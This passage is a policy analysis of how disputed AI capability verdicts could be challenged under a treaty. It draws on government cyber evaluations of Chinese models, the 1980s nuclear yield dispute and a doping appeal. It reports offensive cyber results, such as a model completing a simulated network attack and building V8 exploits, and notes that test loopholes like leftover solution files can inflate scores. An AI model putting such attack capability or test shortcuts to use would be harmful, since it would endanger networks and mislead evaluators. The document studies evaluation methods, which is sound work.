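CAISI also left out the number of attempts at each capability task and the rule for counting them. An accused state should not have to infer these from the scores, and only some of this can be inferred. GLM-5.2's 39.3% on the 285 puzzles is exactly 112 solved, and the stated error of 2.9 points is what 285 separate passes and failures would give. The other models' scores fit the same pattern. CAISI must therefore have given each puzzle one pass-or-fail mark, but the figures don't show whether that mark came from a single attempt or the best of several.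 On the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME, CAISI must have averaged several attempts, because one mark per problem could not produce a score of 98.6%. With one mark each, 29 correct would be 96.7% and 30 would be 100%.

The report includes no results for individual tasks, no transcripts and no description of any check for cheating. It also omits the number of tasks in PortBench, the private test CAISI relied on to reject Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 falls between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. Its cover date is 8 July, but it gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, the day NIST (2026) released the report. Somebody evidently edited the text after the cover date, and in a contested case the accused state would want to know what else had changed.

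### The British comparison

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro separately on its own cyber tasks and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It ran 70 short tasks with five attempts each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, ten times per model with up to 100 million tokens per run.

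| Model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months (level with Opus 4.6) | almost 7 months (level with Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months (level with Opus 4.5) | over 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) |

For GLM-5.2, results on the short tasks matched those on CAISI's cyber benchmarks, which is decent evidence that neither institute's choice of tasks produced the finding. AISI treats The Last Ones as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and because, when a run stalls, it's unclear whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

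AISI also concedes that it did no elicitation specific to these models and that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, which is the objection a company in this position would make. To check the effect of the token budget, it repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per attempt on its full set of 96 tasks, and each Chinese model still matched the same American model. This suggests that changing the budget affects comparisons between models less than it affects absolute scores. An estimated lag could therefore be fairly reliable even where a verdict against a fixed threshold, using the same tests, would depend on the token cap.

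### Kimi K3 and one success in ten

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, before the weights were due to become public, the two institutes issued their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their cyber tests, citing the specifics of the model's hosting setup. They based their rating of the model's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, so they gave the rating a wider margin of error.

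Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for a group that Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, describes as "top, unnamed US models". The missing names make the comparison hard to check. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, the best two models on the same benchmark were Mythos Preview with 57.2% and GPT-5.5 with 40.7%, an average of about 49%. Either the group that averaged 76.2% included stronger models or the institutes had changed the test conditions. They seem to have changed something, because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4%, The Decoder's figure for the second test. The earlier report gives a standard error of 0.9 points for GLM-5.2, so chance probably doesn't explain the rise. The joint assessment doesn't mention the difference.

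The ExploitBench percentages are shares of intermediate milestones reached, out of 16 kinds, not shares of tasks solved. Each task gives a model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asks for the most powerful attack it can build. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, and the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. If a treaty set its limit at 50% on ExploitBench, those American models would be over it if the evaluator counted milestones (76%) and just under it if the evaluator counted only tasks that ended in arbitrary code execution (49%).

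On The Last Ones, a test with a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

This is the closest any of these reports comes to a verdict that a model has a dangerous ability, and it rests on a single run. If that run was genuine, Kimi K3 can complete the attack under the test's conditions, but how often it would succeed is much less certain. The Wilson interval for one success in ten runs is about 2% to 40%. An attacker would need about 114 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success at the lower rate, and five at the upper rate.

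The ten runs do not settle whether Kimi K3 is less reliable than the best American models, which finished six and seven times out of ten. If Kimi K3 and the model with six successes were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The average number of steps and the ExploitBench results better support the institutes' finding that Kimi K3 performs significantly below those models.

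A treaty that banned any model able to finish The Last Ones would have to specify how many attempts a model gets and how many must succeed. Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten attempts, so it would be banned if one success in ten were enough. If the rule were one success in five, the result would depend on which five runs the evaluator happened to make, since exactly half of the possible groups of five include the success. If most attempts had to succeed, the model would fall well short of the threshold.

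Moonshot or Beijing could also dispute whether the simulation result applies to real networks. The institutes acknowledge that The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the target that its designers built in. TechInformed concluded that the successful attempt did not show how reliably Kimi K3 could attack corporate networks. If the true success rate were one in ten, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run costs $46 with GLM-5.2, so 22 runs would cost about $1,000 if Kimi K3's price were similar. However, an attacker would probably not get that many attempts on a defended network.

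The joint assessment discloses less about method than the GLM-5.2 report. It refers readers to earlier reports for the rating method, and it gives no number format, no scaffold and no budget for ExploitBench. It also doesn't state how many of the nine unfinished attempts on The Last Ones ran out of tokens, which Moonshot would need to know to argue that the token cap held its model back. It does report how many tasks reached each milestone on ExploitBench, which reveals nothing about the solutions.

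### Replies and later estimates

Neither the three companies nor the Chinese government seems to have replied publicly to the test results. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentator's summary, China's embassy did call other accusations "entirely unfounded". These were that Moonshot had trained on restricted American chips and had copied abilities from American models by training on their outputs (distillation). Even if true, they would not affect a capability verdict, because a threshold concerns what a model can do and not how it learned to do it.

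The silence is not surprising, because a finding that a model lags brings no penalty, and a government worried about export controls may not mind if its models appear to lag. As a result, these cases offer no example of an evaluator answering a formal challenge, releasing extra records or correcting a result under pressure. They also show that a challenge would often start without a competing measurement. Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, so CAISI had nothing to compare its own with. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, although the companies may have tested others privately.

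Neither institute appears to have published an evaluation of a newer Chinese model between the Kimi K3 assessment and the end of November 2026. AISI had said that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other two once the weights were public, but it seems not to have published any such results. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and one from Epoch AI of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the gap may grow to nine months. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro is on the high side of this range, though the tests differ. Tom's Hardware also notes that Chinese models slipped a little when Artificial Analysis added new benchmarks to its index.

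The lag has settled little for American politicians. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies adopt Chinese models, and warned that these models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind for a year, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up. One reason she gives is that they suspect benchmarks do not capture everything. Because of that suspicion, even if an accused state got a verdict overturned, the accusing government might still believe that the model had the ability and the test had missed it.

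## How were disputed measurements settled in nuclear testing and in sport?

Unlike the institutes that tested the Chinese models, the accusers in two older disputes had to defend their measurements. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed limit, based on seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. In 2011 the International Ski Federation (FIS) banned an Estonian skier, Andrus Veerpalu, after a laboratory found signs of artificial growth hormone in his blood. In both cases the instruments worked, and the dispute was over how the accuser inferred a violation from the readings.

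### From a seismic signal to kilotons

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to a yield of 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is 10¹² calories, roughly the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The US Senate had still not approved the treaty in 1988, but both governments considered themselves bound by it. American scientists had no routine access to the Soviet test site, so they estimated yields from a distance. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, explains how.

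Seismologists first calculate a magnitude from P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and arrive first:

m = log(A/T) + B

A is the size of the wave in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. Single readings of the same explosion typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 units. Corrections for the local geology under each station reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.15, and averaging over many stations reduces it further. The second step converts the magnitude to a yield, Y:

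m = a + b × log Y + bias correction

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. The last term allows for differences between test sites in how well the rock transmits seismic waves.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. The United States kept its own constants for P waves classified, but the Office gives a complete formula for another type of wave, called Lg, at sites like Nevada:

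m = 3.943 + 1.124 × log Y − 0.0829 × (log Y)²

This formula gives a magnitude of about 6.0 for a 150-kiloton explosion and about 6.2 for a 280-kiloton one. A seismologist who overlooked a difference of 0.2 between two sites could therefore mistake a legal 150-kiloton test for one nearly twice the limit.

The known yields came from the American test site in Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara. Evernden and Marsh (1987) noted that the United States had published enough of its own yields to allow an accurate formula for Nevada. But the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly, so an explosion of the same yield looks larger there. Early American formulas did not account for this difference and treated all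 explosions in granite alike. The United States revised its formulas several times over two decades.

### The accusation against the Soviet Union

In March 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method, and that the same methods put about the same number of American tests above it.

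A country that tests at the limit will seem to exceed it about half the time, because the estimates scatter on both sides of the true value. The Office calculated that if the Soviet Union had exploded 20 devices of exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92% chance that at least one would have measured 225 kilotons or more. It was better to judge the estimates as a whole, and statistical studies concluded that together they looked like those of a country observing a 150-kiloton limit. One of the first came from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. Its head of treaty verification told a Senate committee of this conclusion less than two weeks before the President's report.

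The government confused the debate by the way it described the accuracy of its seismic estimates. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiations on test limits, told senators that the estimates had a "factor-of-two uncertainty", so a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The Office called this description misleading. A factor of two means the true yield has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. A 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and three such tests had about a one in 64,000 chance of all doing so.

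Those odds hold only if the errors are random. A wrong correction for the geology would shift every estimate of Soviet yields in the same direction, and more tests would not reveal it. The dispute therefore depended on how much larger an explosion of the same yield looks at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada, which the United States could not establish well from outside the Soviet Union.

Documents sent to the Senate in 1976 record the two governments' understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. The Office thought an estimate would have to reach about 180 or 190 kilotons before anyone could conclude that a violation had probably occurred. But the two governments had not agreed how accurate the measurements had to be. In 1974 American officials had accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two. When a new on-site method promised a factor of 1.3,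 that became the acceptable level, and many people believed the government had chosen it only because the new method could reach it.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In the new method, called CORRTEX, engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shorts it out from the bottom up. Engineers calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens and the properties of the surrounding rock, so the result does not depend on how seismic waves travel across a continent.

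The treaty's original protocol would also have helped, because it required each side to hand over geological data and the results of two calibration explosions for each geologically distinct test area. But it took effect only on ratification, which the Senate was holding up partly because it doubted that Soviet yields could be measured. The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the yields the other declared.

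In July 1987 the Soviet Union, the accused state, proposed a way to settle the dispute: American scientists would measure a test at its site with both CORRTEX and seismic methods, and Soviet scientists would do the same in Nevada. The two governments agreed to this in December, and teams visited each other's sites in January 1988 to prepare. The Joint Verification Experiment, held later that year, included an explosion at Semipalatinsk whose yield was measured both from the shock wave and seismically. Under the experiment's protocol, the Soviet Union also revealed the yields of five earlier tests.

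Each known yield at Semipalatinsk helped seismologists calibrate the site's own formula, which they could then apply to old recordings. People outside government could do this work too. Soviet scientists published yields for some past tests, and Ringdal (1989), in *NORSAR P-wave detection and yield estimation of selected Semipalatinsk explosions*, set out to compare them with magnitudes from a seismic array in Norway. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) had already used distant recordings to estimate yields for the tests reported at one part of the site between 1965 and 1988. *RMS Lg as a Yield Estimator in Eurasia. Part 1* analyses Soviet station recordings that American scientists obtained through the bilateral talks.

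No court or panel ever ruled on the accusation. The Office of Technology Assessment had already judged the Soviet record consistent with compliance before the experiment. The experiment then provided a yield measurement that neither government had to take on trust. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, with a new protocol on verification.

### The ban on Andrus Veerpalu

Veerpalu's case did end in a ruling. He had won two Olympic gold medals in cross-country skiing when a tester took his blood on 29 January 2011. A laboratory in Cologne analysed it for human growth hormone, which the body also makes. The natural level can vary as much as 500-fold over a day, so a high level alone doesn't prove doping. The test instead measures the ratio between two forms of the hormone. Injections raise the share of one form, so a high ratio suggests doping. The laboratory uses two different kits,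 and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets a cut-off for each, called a decision limit. An athlete is guilty only if the ratio exceeds the limit on both kits, in both the first sample (A) and the backup (B).

| | Kit 1 | Kit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision limit | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Veerpalu's A sample | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| Veerpalu's B sample | 2.73 | 2.00 |

The International Ski Federation (FIS) banned Andrus Veerpalu for three years. He appealed, and in March 2013 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban. *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* (2013) says that many factors suggested he had taken growth hormone. The panel also found that the Cologne laboratory was properly accredited and that the test could reliably detect abuse of the hormone. FIS lost because it had not proved that the decision limits were right.

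### Where the decision limits came from

WADA wanted no more than one clean sample in 10,000 to test positive, a specificity of 99.99%. To calculate the first limits, it started with 300 samples collected from athletes in 2009. Many contained too little hormone to use, and the results for African and Caucasian athletes were too different to combine. WADA based the limits on the African men because their ratios were higher, so the resulting limits also protected everyone else. That left 45 samples for Kit 1 and 48 for Kit 2.

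WADA wanted a limit that only one clean sample in 10,000 would reach, but a set of 45 clean samples has less than a one in 200 chance of including even one value that high. WADA therefore had to fit a curve to the samples and extend it beyond them to find the limit. The lognormal and gamma curves both fitted the samples and agreed fairly well in the middle, but they differed at the far end, where the limit lay. WADA chose the lognormal because it gave the higher limit.

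WADA then checked the limits against two later sets of samples. In the table, a low p means that a curve fitted the data poorly, because data like these would be unlikely if the curve were right.

| Study | Men's samples, Kit 1 | Men's samples, Kit 2 | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check, combined with the 2009 data | 801 | 142 | p = 0.04 | p = 0.53 |
| Second check | 1,297 | 352 | p < 0.01 | p = 0.243 |

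The lognormal curve no longer fitted, so WADA switched to the gamma and reported that its original limits were safely high. The Court of Arbitration for Sport did not accept this as confirmation. The judges thought that if WADA had kept the lognormal curve, the later data would have produced much higher limits than the published ones. They did not object in principle to using different curves for different data sets. But the change meant that the later studies could not make up for the small first one, especially for Kit 2, for which only 142 men's samples were available when WADA published the limits in June 2010.

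Another weakness was that WADA left seven samples out of the second check because they looked suspicious, were known to come from hormone users, or had arrived in poor condition. Leaving out real users is sensible, but if WADA drops a clean athlete's sample as suspicious because its ratio is very high, the limit comes out too low and a similar clean athlete may later test positive. FIS said that some of the excluded athletes had admitted using the hormone or had medical permission for it, but the panel could not tell which samples WADA had dropped for which reason.

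WADA's scientists first said they had used the lognormal curve throughout. FIS disclosed the switch to the gamma curve only in December 2012, six months after the hearing, in answer to the panel's questions. The panel did not think anyone had tried to mislead it. Outside scientists had reviewed the science behind the test, but FIS gave no evidence that they had reviewed the calculation of the limits, and the panel could not reconstruct that calculation.

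All four of Veerpalu's readings had to be over the limit, so doubt about one was enough to clear him. His B sample measured 2.00 on Kit 2, where the limit was 1.68, but the judges could not reasonably rule out that a correct limit would have been above 2.00.

### What Veerpalu could see

On 13 April 2011, Veerpalu asked for the laboratory's documentation of his test, and he received it two days later. FIS told him that it contained all the relevant documents. His scientific expert watched the laboratory open and analyse the B sample and reported no irregularities. He asked the laboratory four technical questions, and it answered them and corrected a page that gave the wrong ratio.

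None of this explained the decision limits. On appeal FIS also handed over its complete file, the accreditation papers and a recording of the first hearing, but these did not explain the limits either. Most of the useful detail came out because the panel sent FIS ten written questions after the hearing and let Veerpalu's side comment on each set of answers. An AI evaluator could likewise give an accused state every log of the runs of the state's model without explaining how the threshold was set.

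The panel also excluded the results of Veerpalu's earlier tests because nobody could check them. FIS said that these results had been "suspiciously high", but it had not given him the laboratory records.

FasterSkier, a skiing news site, thought the Veerpalu ruling made it impossible to prosecute anyone else with the same limits. A disciplinary body relied heavily on the ruling in Juha Lallukka's case, and WADA had to appeal, as the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 WADA vs Juha Lallukka* records. But athletes who disputed the test could still lose. The same court banned the cyclist Patrick Sinkewitz for eight years over a sample taken four weeks after Veerpalu's, although he too challenged the test's reliability, according to *Cycling doping hGH eight year suspension imposed on Patrick Sinkewitz*.

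The Veerpalu panel had left WADA a way to restore its limits. It accepted that a sound new study might confirm, raise or lower them. The study would need more samples, a written reason for each one excluded, and a full account of which curves WADA had tried and what limit each would have given.

### Where the comparisons fail

A nuclear explosion has a yield whether or not anyone measures it. Seismometers and a cable crushed by the explosion can go wrong in different ways, so if their estimates agree, they are probably right. Yield counts only energy released promptly, and there is no generally accepted definition of "promptly", but the resulting disagreement over kilotons is slight. By contrast, a model's time horizon on cyber tasks depends heavily on the token budget, so two evaluators with different budgets could both be right. A calibration experiment could not choose between them, because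 they would be measuring different things.

The growth hormone case is a closer match. Veerpalu either took the hormone or did not, but the ratio used as evidence depended partly on the test kit, and each kit needed its own limit. A cyber score is a similarly indirect measure of capability. WADA could estimate how often its test would accuse an innocent person because there are thousands of clean athletes to sample. AI evaluators have no comparable supply of models that everyone agrees are below a threshold. They also have no equivalent of a nuclear device with a known yield. The nearest substitute is a weaker reference model, which can serve as a reference only if the parties agree to treat it as one.

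Openness also did less harm in the nuclear case. Anyone with good instruments could record Soviet tests, and the array in Norway detected a quarter-kiloton test from 3,800 kilometres away. Outsiders could therefore make their own estimates even though the official American formula was secret. Publishing the formula would not have changed how seismic waves travel through rock. A state could try to muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the Office of Technology Assessment did not consider this feasible above 10 kilotons, far below the limit in dispute. Held-out test tasks, by contrast, lose their value once an evaluator publishes them.

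An AI dispute should be easier to settle in one respect. A nuclear explosion happens once and an athlete's blood sample runs out, but an evaluator that has kept an exact copy of the model can retest it as often as the two sides like, provided it still has tasks the model has not seen.

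## Which facts must the accused state see?

As with Veerpalu's laboratory file, the records that an evaluator hands over may leave out the fact in dispute. Which facts an accused state needs depends on what it wants to argue, and it has six possible objections:

- The test conditions fell outside the terms of the threshold.
- The model had outside help.
- Chance or selection produced the score.
- The evaluator tested an altered model.
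- The grader passed wrong answers.
- The tasks do not measure the forbidden capability.

### What would settle each objection

To object to the test conditions, the accused state compares the text of the agreement with the evaluator's settings: the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools, the safeguards and any further training. Suppose the agreement caps each attempt at 10 million tokens and the evaluator allowed 50 million. The evaluator clearly exceeded the cap, but can reply that this made no difference. The number of tokens each successful attempt used would settle that. If the model needed fewer than 10 million tokens on 25 of the 27 solved tasks, the objection removes only two tasks and the verdict stands. If the agreement has no cap, no fact about the test can confirm or defeat the objection, and the dispute is about how to read the agreement.

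Help can reach a model through its scaffold, its prompt, the internet or feedback on its answers. The state would need the scaffold's code (or its name, if it is public), the general prompt, any hints the evaluator wrote for single tasks, and a list of the tasks the evaluator used to tune the scaffold. Internet access matters because people post solutions to hacking puzzles online. The state should also ask whether the evaluator searched the transcripts for shortcuts and how it scored attempts that contained them. The objection that this help explains the result is strong if a much weaker model does nearly as well with the same scaffold. It is weak if the evaluator used a public scaffold, tuned it on other tasks and cut off the internet, and the weaker model solved almost nothing.

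To show that luck produced the score, the state needs the successes and attempts for every task, the counting rule and a list of exclusions. The list should include attempts the evaluator discarded after a crash and tasks it dropped, and indicate whether the evaluator dropped those tasks before or after seeing the results. Even a careful report can omit such details. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI describes SWE-bench Verified as a set of 489 problems but doesn't explain why 11 of the full set's 500 are missing.

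To argue that the evaluator picked the best of several setups, the accused state needs to know how many setups the evaluator tried, how each scored and which tasks the evaluator used to compare them. The evaluator's best defence is a dated plan. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice, in which evaluators write and approve their experiments, and even draft their report, before they start work on the model. A plan that names one setup and one counting rule would defeat the state's charge.

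The evaluator may also have tested something other than the model the state is responsible for, such as an older version or a copy that a third party had modified. For an open-weight model, the state can settle this by comparing the evaluator's hash of the model file with its own. A hash is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. The developer of a closed model can check the version name and the dates of access against its own records. The number format and the serving software matter less to the state, because errors in them usually lower the score.

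If the evaluator trained the model further, the state needs a description of the training data and the model's scores before and after. Training that removes safeguards does not always raise a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, cites an OpenAI model that did better on two tests with its safeguards than without them.

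The risk to the state from bad grading depends on the grader. If the model must read out a long secret string and a program compares it with the right one, the grader will hardly ever pass a wrong answer, and the only question is how the model got the string. If a second language model marks long answers, the state needs the marking guide, the grader's name and version, and the results of a check against human markers, including how often the grader passed a wrong answer. An overall measure of agreement, though enough for full credit under STREAM, is too coarse, because a grader that agrees with experts 95% of the time may make all its mistakes in the model's favour.

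The objection that the tasks measure the wrong thing is the hardest to test. The state would need to know the number and kinds of tasks, how long an expert needs for each, who wrote them and when, and how the evaluator chose these 40 from any larger pool. If the agreement states its threshold in words, the state would also need to know how the evaluator set the cut-off score.

Some errors in a cut-off would show up only in a detailed account. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the scores of human experts on six tests. The model beat the experts on three. But on one of the six, a virology test, the experts took a harder version that required them to find all the correct answers, while the model had to pick just one. The version makes a large difference. OpenAI's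 o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one answer, and 44% when SecureBio, the organisation that built the test, ran the harder version, although the two sets of questions also differed slightly. If an evaluator used the experts' score as its cut-off, the accused state should ask which version the experts took.

Some tests can show that a model lacks a capability but are poor evidence that it has one. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a multiple-choice laboratory test on which a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, while a higher score would be only minor evidence that it has that skill. Developers need such tests to decide when a model is safe to release, but a high score is weak support for a verdict against a state. The accused state should therefore ask what score the evaluator had fixed in advance as evidence of the capability.

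### The facts and the minimum

The table lists ten kinds of fact and the objections each can help test. Control results are scores from runs that check the test itself, such as runs of a weaker reference model.

| Fact | What it includes | Objections it tests | Minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and serving | Hash or version name, number format, further training | Altered model, conditions | **Yes** |
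| Test conditions | Scaffold, general prompts, budgets, feedback, internet access, safeguards | Conditions, outside help | **Yes** |
| Setups tried and discarded | Score of each, and the tasks used to choose between them | Selection, outside help | |
| Attempts and counting | Attempts per task, scoring rule, exclusions with reasons | Chance, conditions | **Yes** |
| Task set and cut-off | Number, kind and difficulty of tasks, basis of the cut-off | Wrong tasks | |
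| Grading | Method, marking guide, rate of false passes | Wrong grading | |
| Control results | Scores of a weaker model and of human experts, and a repeat of the developer's own tests | Outside help, altered model, wrong tasks | |
| Per-task results without content | Successes, attempts and tokens for each numbered task | Chance, and the weight of every other objection | **Yes** |
| Transcripts | Everything the model read, wrote and did | Outside help, wrong grading | |
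| The tasks | Instructions, target systems, reference solutions | Wrong tasks, wrong grading | |

The state needs the four minimum facts for every objection because an evaluator can answer almost any proven fault by claiming that it did not affect the verdict. To show otherwise, the state must know which tasks the total includes and how the evaluator counted them, and it must be able to run the same model under the same conditions. If the evaluator withholds any of the four, the state may find a fault but will struggle to prove that it mattered. With all four, it can test the objections about conditions, chance and an altered model almost completely. For the others, it can at least work out how many tasks it would have to remove from the total to change the verdict.

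Suppose that the evaluator in the invented treaty case supplies a list of 40 numbered tasks with the model's successes on each:

| Successes in five attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 13 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The state can use the formula for recounting attempts to see what other rules would have produced. On average, the model would solve about 24 tasks with three attempts at each, 22 with two and 18 with one. A rule requiring three successes in five attempts would credit it with 17. Arguing for three attempts instead of five would not help the state. It would have to argue for a single attempt or a majority rule, if the agreement gives it grounds for either.

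The list also reduces what else the state needs to see. To bring the number of solved tasks below the limit of 20, the state must remove eight of the 27. Six of the 27 rest on one successful attempt each and four rest on two. The state could overturn the verdict by finding as few as ten faulty successes. These would be the six single ones and both successes on two of the other four tasks. It could start by asking for the 14 transcripts of successful attempts on these ten tasks. Without the list, it would have to ask for all 200 transcripts.

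### What the published standards require

The main standards for AI testing were written for developers, customers and regulators, not for an accused state. The network's July 2026 guide mostly covers what an evaluator should record, and STREAM covers what a developer should publish about tests of its own model.

| Fact | The network's guide | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and serving | Record | Publish, and compare with the released version |
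| Test conditions | Record | Publish; full credit requires budgets |
| Setups tried and discarded | Record, with reasons | Publish results under other major conditions, or state that there were none |
| Attempts and counting | Record | Publish the number of runs and any unusual scoring |
| Task set and cut-off | Record what the tasks measure; interpreting scores is out of scope | Publish, and state whether the cut-off came before the test |
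| Grading | Check automatic graders against human judgment | Publish the method and the level of agreement |
| Control results | Compare with published scores | Publish an expert score or another comparison |
| Per-task results | Keep, as part of the logs | Not required |
| Transcripts | Keep | Not required |
| The tasks | Keep private where contamination is a risk | Publish one example, with sensitive parts removed if necessary |

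STREAM would give an accused state three of the four minimum facts, but not the per-task results. McCaslin and colleagues require only summary statistics, and encourage but do not require a plot of the full distribution of results. An evaluator who followed the network's guide would have the logs needed to compile per-task results, but the guide advises only keeping them, so the evaluator could still refuse to show them to the state.

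NIST's draft guide, which opened for comment in January 2026, comes closer to closing this gap. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the guide's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and endorses its description of publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, want evaluators to report how much results on each task vary between runs.

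They also want NIST to make releasing transcripts a precondition for judging whether an AI agent is safe. On a customer-service benchmark, they used transcripts to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores alone would not have shown. The same argument applies to a capability verdict. But the draft only asks evaluators to "consider" publishing per-task results, and its practices are voluntary.

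The network cites the requirements for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility in Appendix 3 of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The accused state could use each requirement to request facts. It would need the model version, test conditions and counting rule to judge reproducibility; the grading, control results and discarded setups to judge internal validity; and the task set and the basis for the cut-off to judge external validity.

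An evaluator's willingness to share these facts may depend on who is asking. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by members of the network, distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight institutions, and the developers or owners of the system. Developers may need detailed findings, including weaknesses, to improve the model. An accused state answers for the model, so it belongs with the developers, but the evaluator may trust it less than any other government. The post also asks evaluators to disclose their own interest in the result, and an institute run by a rival government would have such an interest.

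When details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM has the developer show them to an independent third party, which confirms in the published report that it has seen them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a government AI safety or security institute for this role. In a dispute between states, such an institute could belong to the accuser or its ally, so the accused state would need a say in choosing the third party.

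Developers have not fully met these standards even when reporting on themselves. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team chose them for being among the most detailed available, and all three came out before STREAM existed. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and the team sent its assessments to the companies for comment. Only eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one test. No report gave an example question, full elicitation details, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 left out the counting rule and the per-task results, so it supplied about half of the minimum.

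### The case for showing the tasks

Two audits in 2026 are the best argument for also letting the state see the tasks. In February, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests, which reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set of 500. In June, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, which it describes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

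Researchers had used both benchmarks for more than a year before these corrections. A secret test has far fewer readers, so its errors will probably last longer. The accused state also has a stronger motive than anyone else to look for them. The other nine kinds of fact would expose only some faults. If every model fails a task, the per-task results will suggest a fault in the task, but passing a task that is much easier than its label implies just looks like a success.

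However, errors like the ones OpenAI found lower a score, because the tests reject correct solutions. A wrong reference answer usually has the same effect. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors of this kind in their customer-service benchmark, where agents lost marks for tasks they had solved.

A state that demands the tasks may therefore damage its own case. Suppose the 13 tasks the model failed in the invented test were faulty at the same rate as the problems OpenAI audited, which would make about eight invalid. If the evaluator dropped those eight, the score would rise from 27 out of 40 to 27 out of 32, or 84%. If the evaluator repaired them instead, the model might solve some of them.

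The audits are less informative about errors that would help the state. OpenAI looked at problems that models often failed, where one would expect to find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient turn up among the problems that models pass. In a cyber test, for example, the target machine might have a weak password its designers never intended, or a solution file might be left on the disk. To overturn the verdict, the state would need to find faults like these in eight of the 27 solved tasks, or 30%. That rate would be high but not far-fetched, given that the two audits found 42% and 59%. The state would have to see the tasks and transcripts together, but only for the 27 solved tasks, since faults in the other 13 cannot help it.

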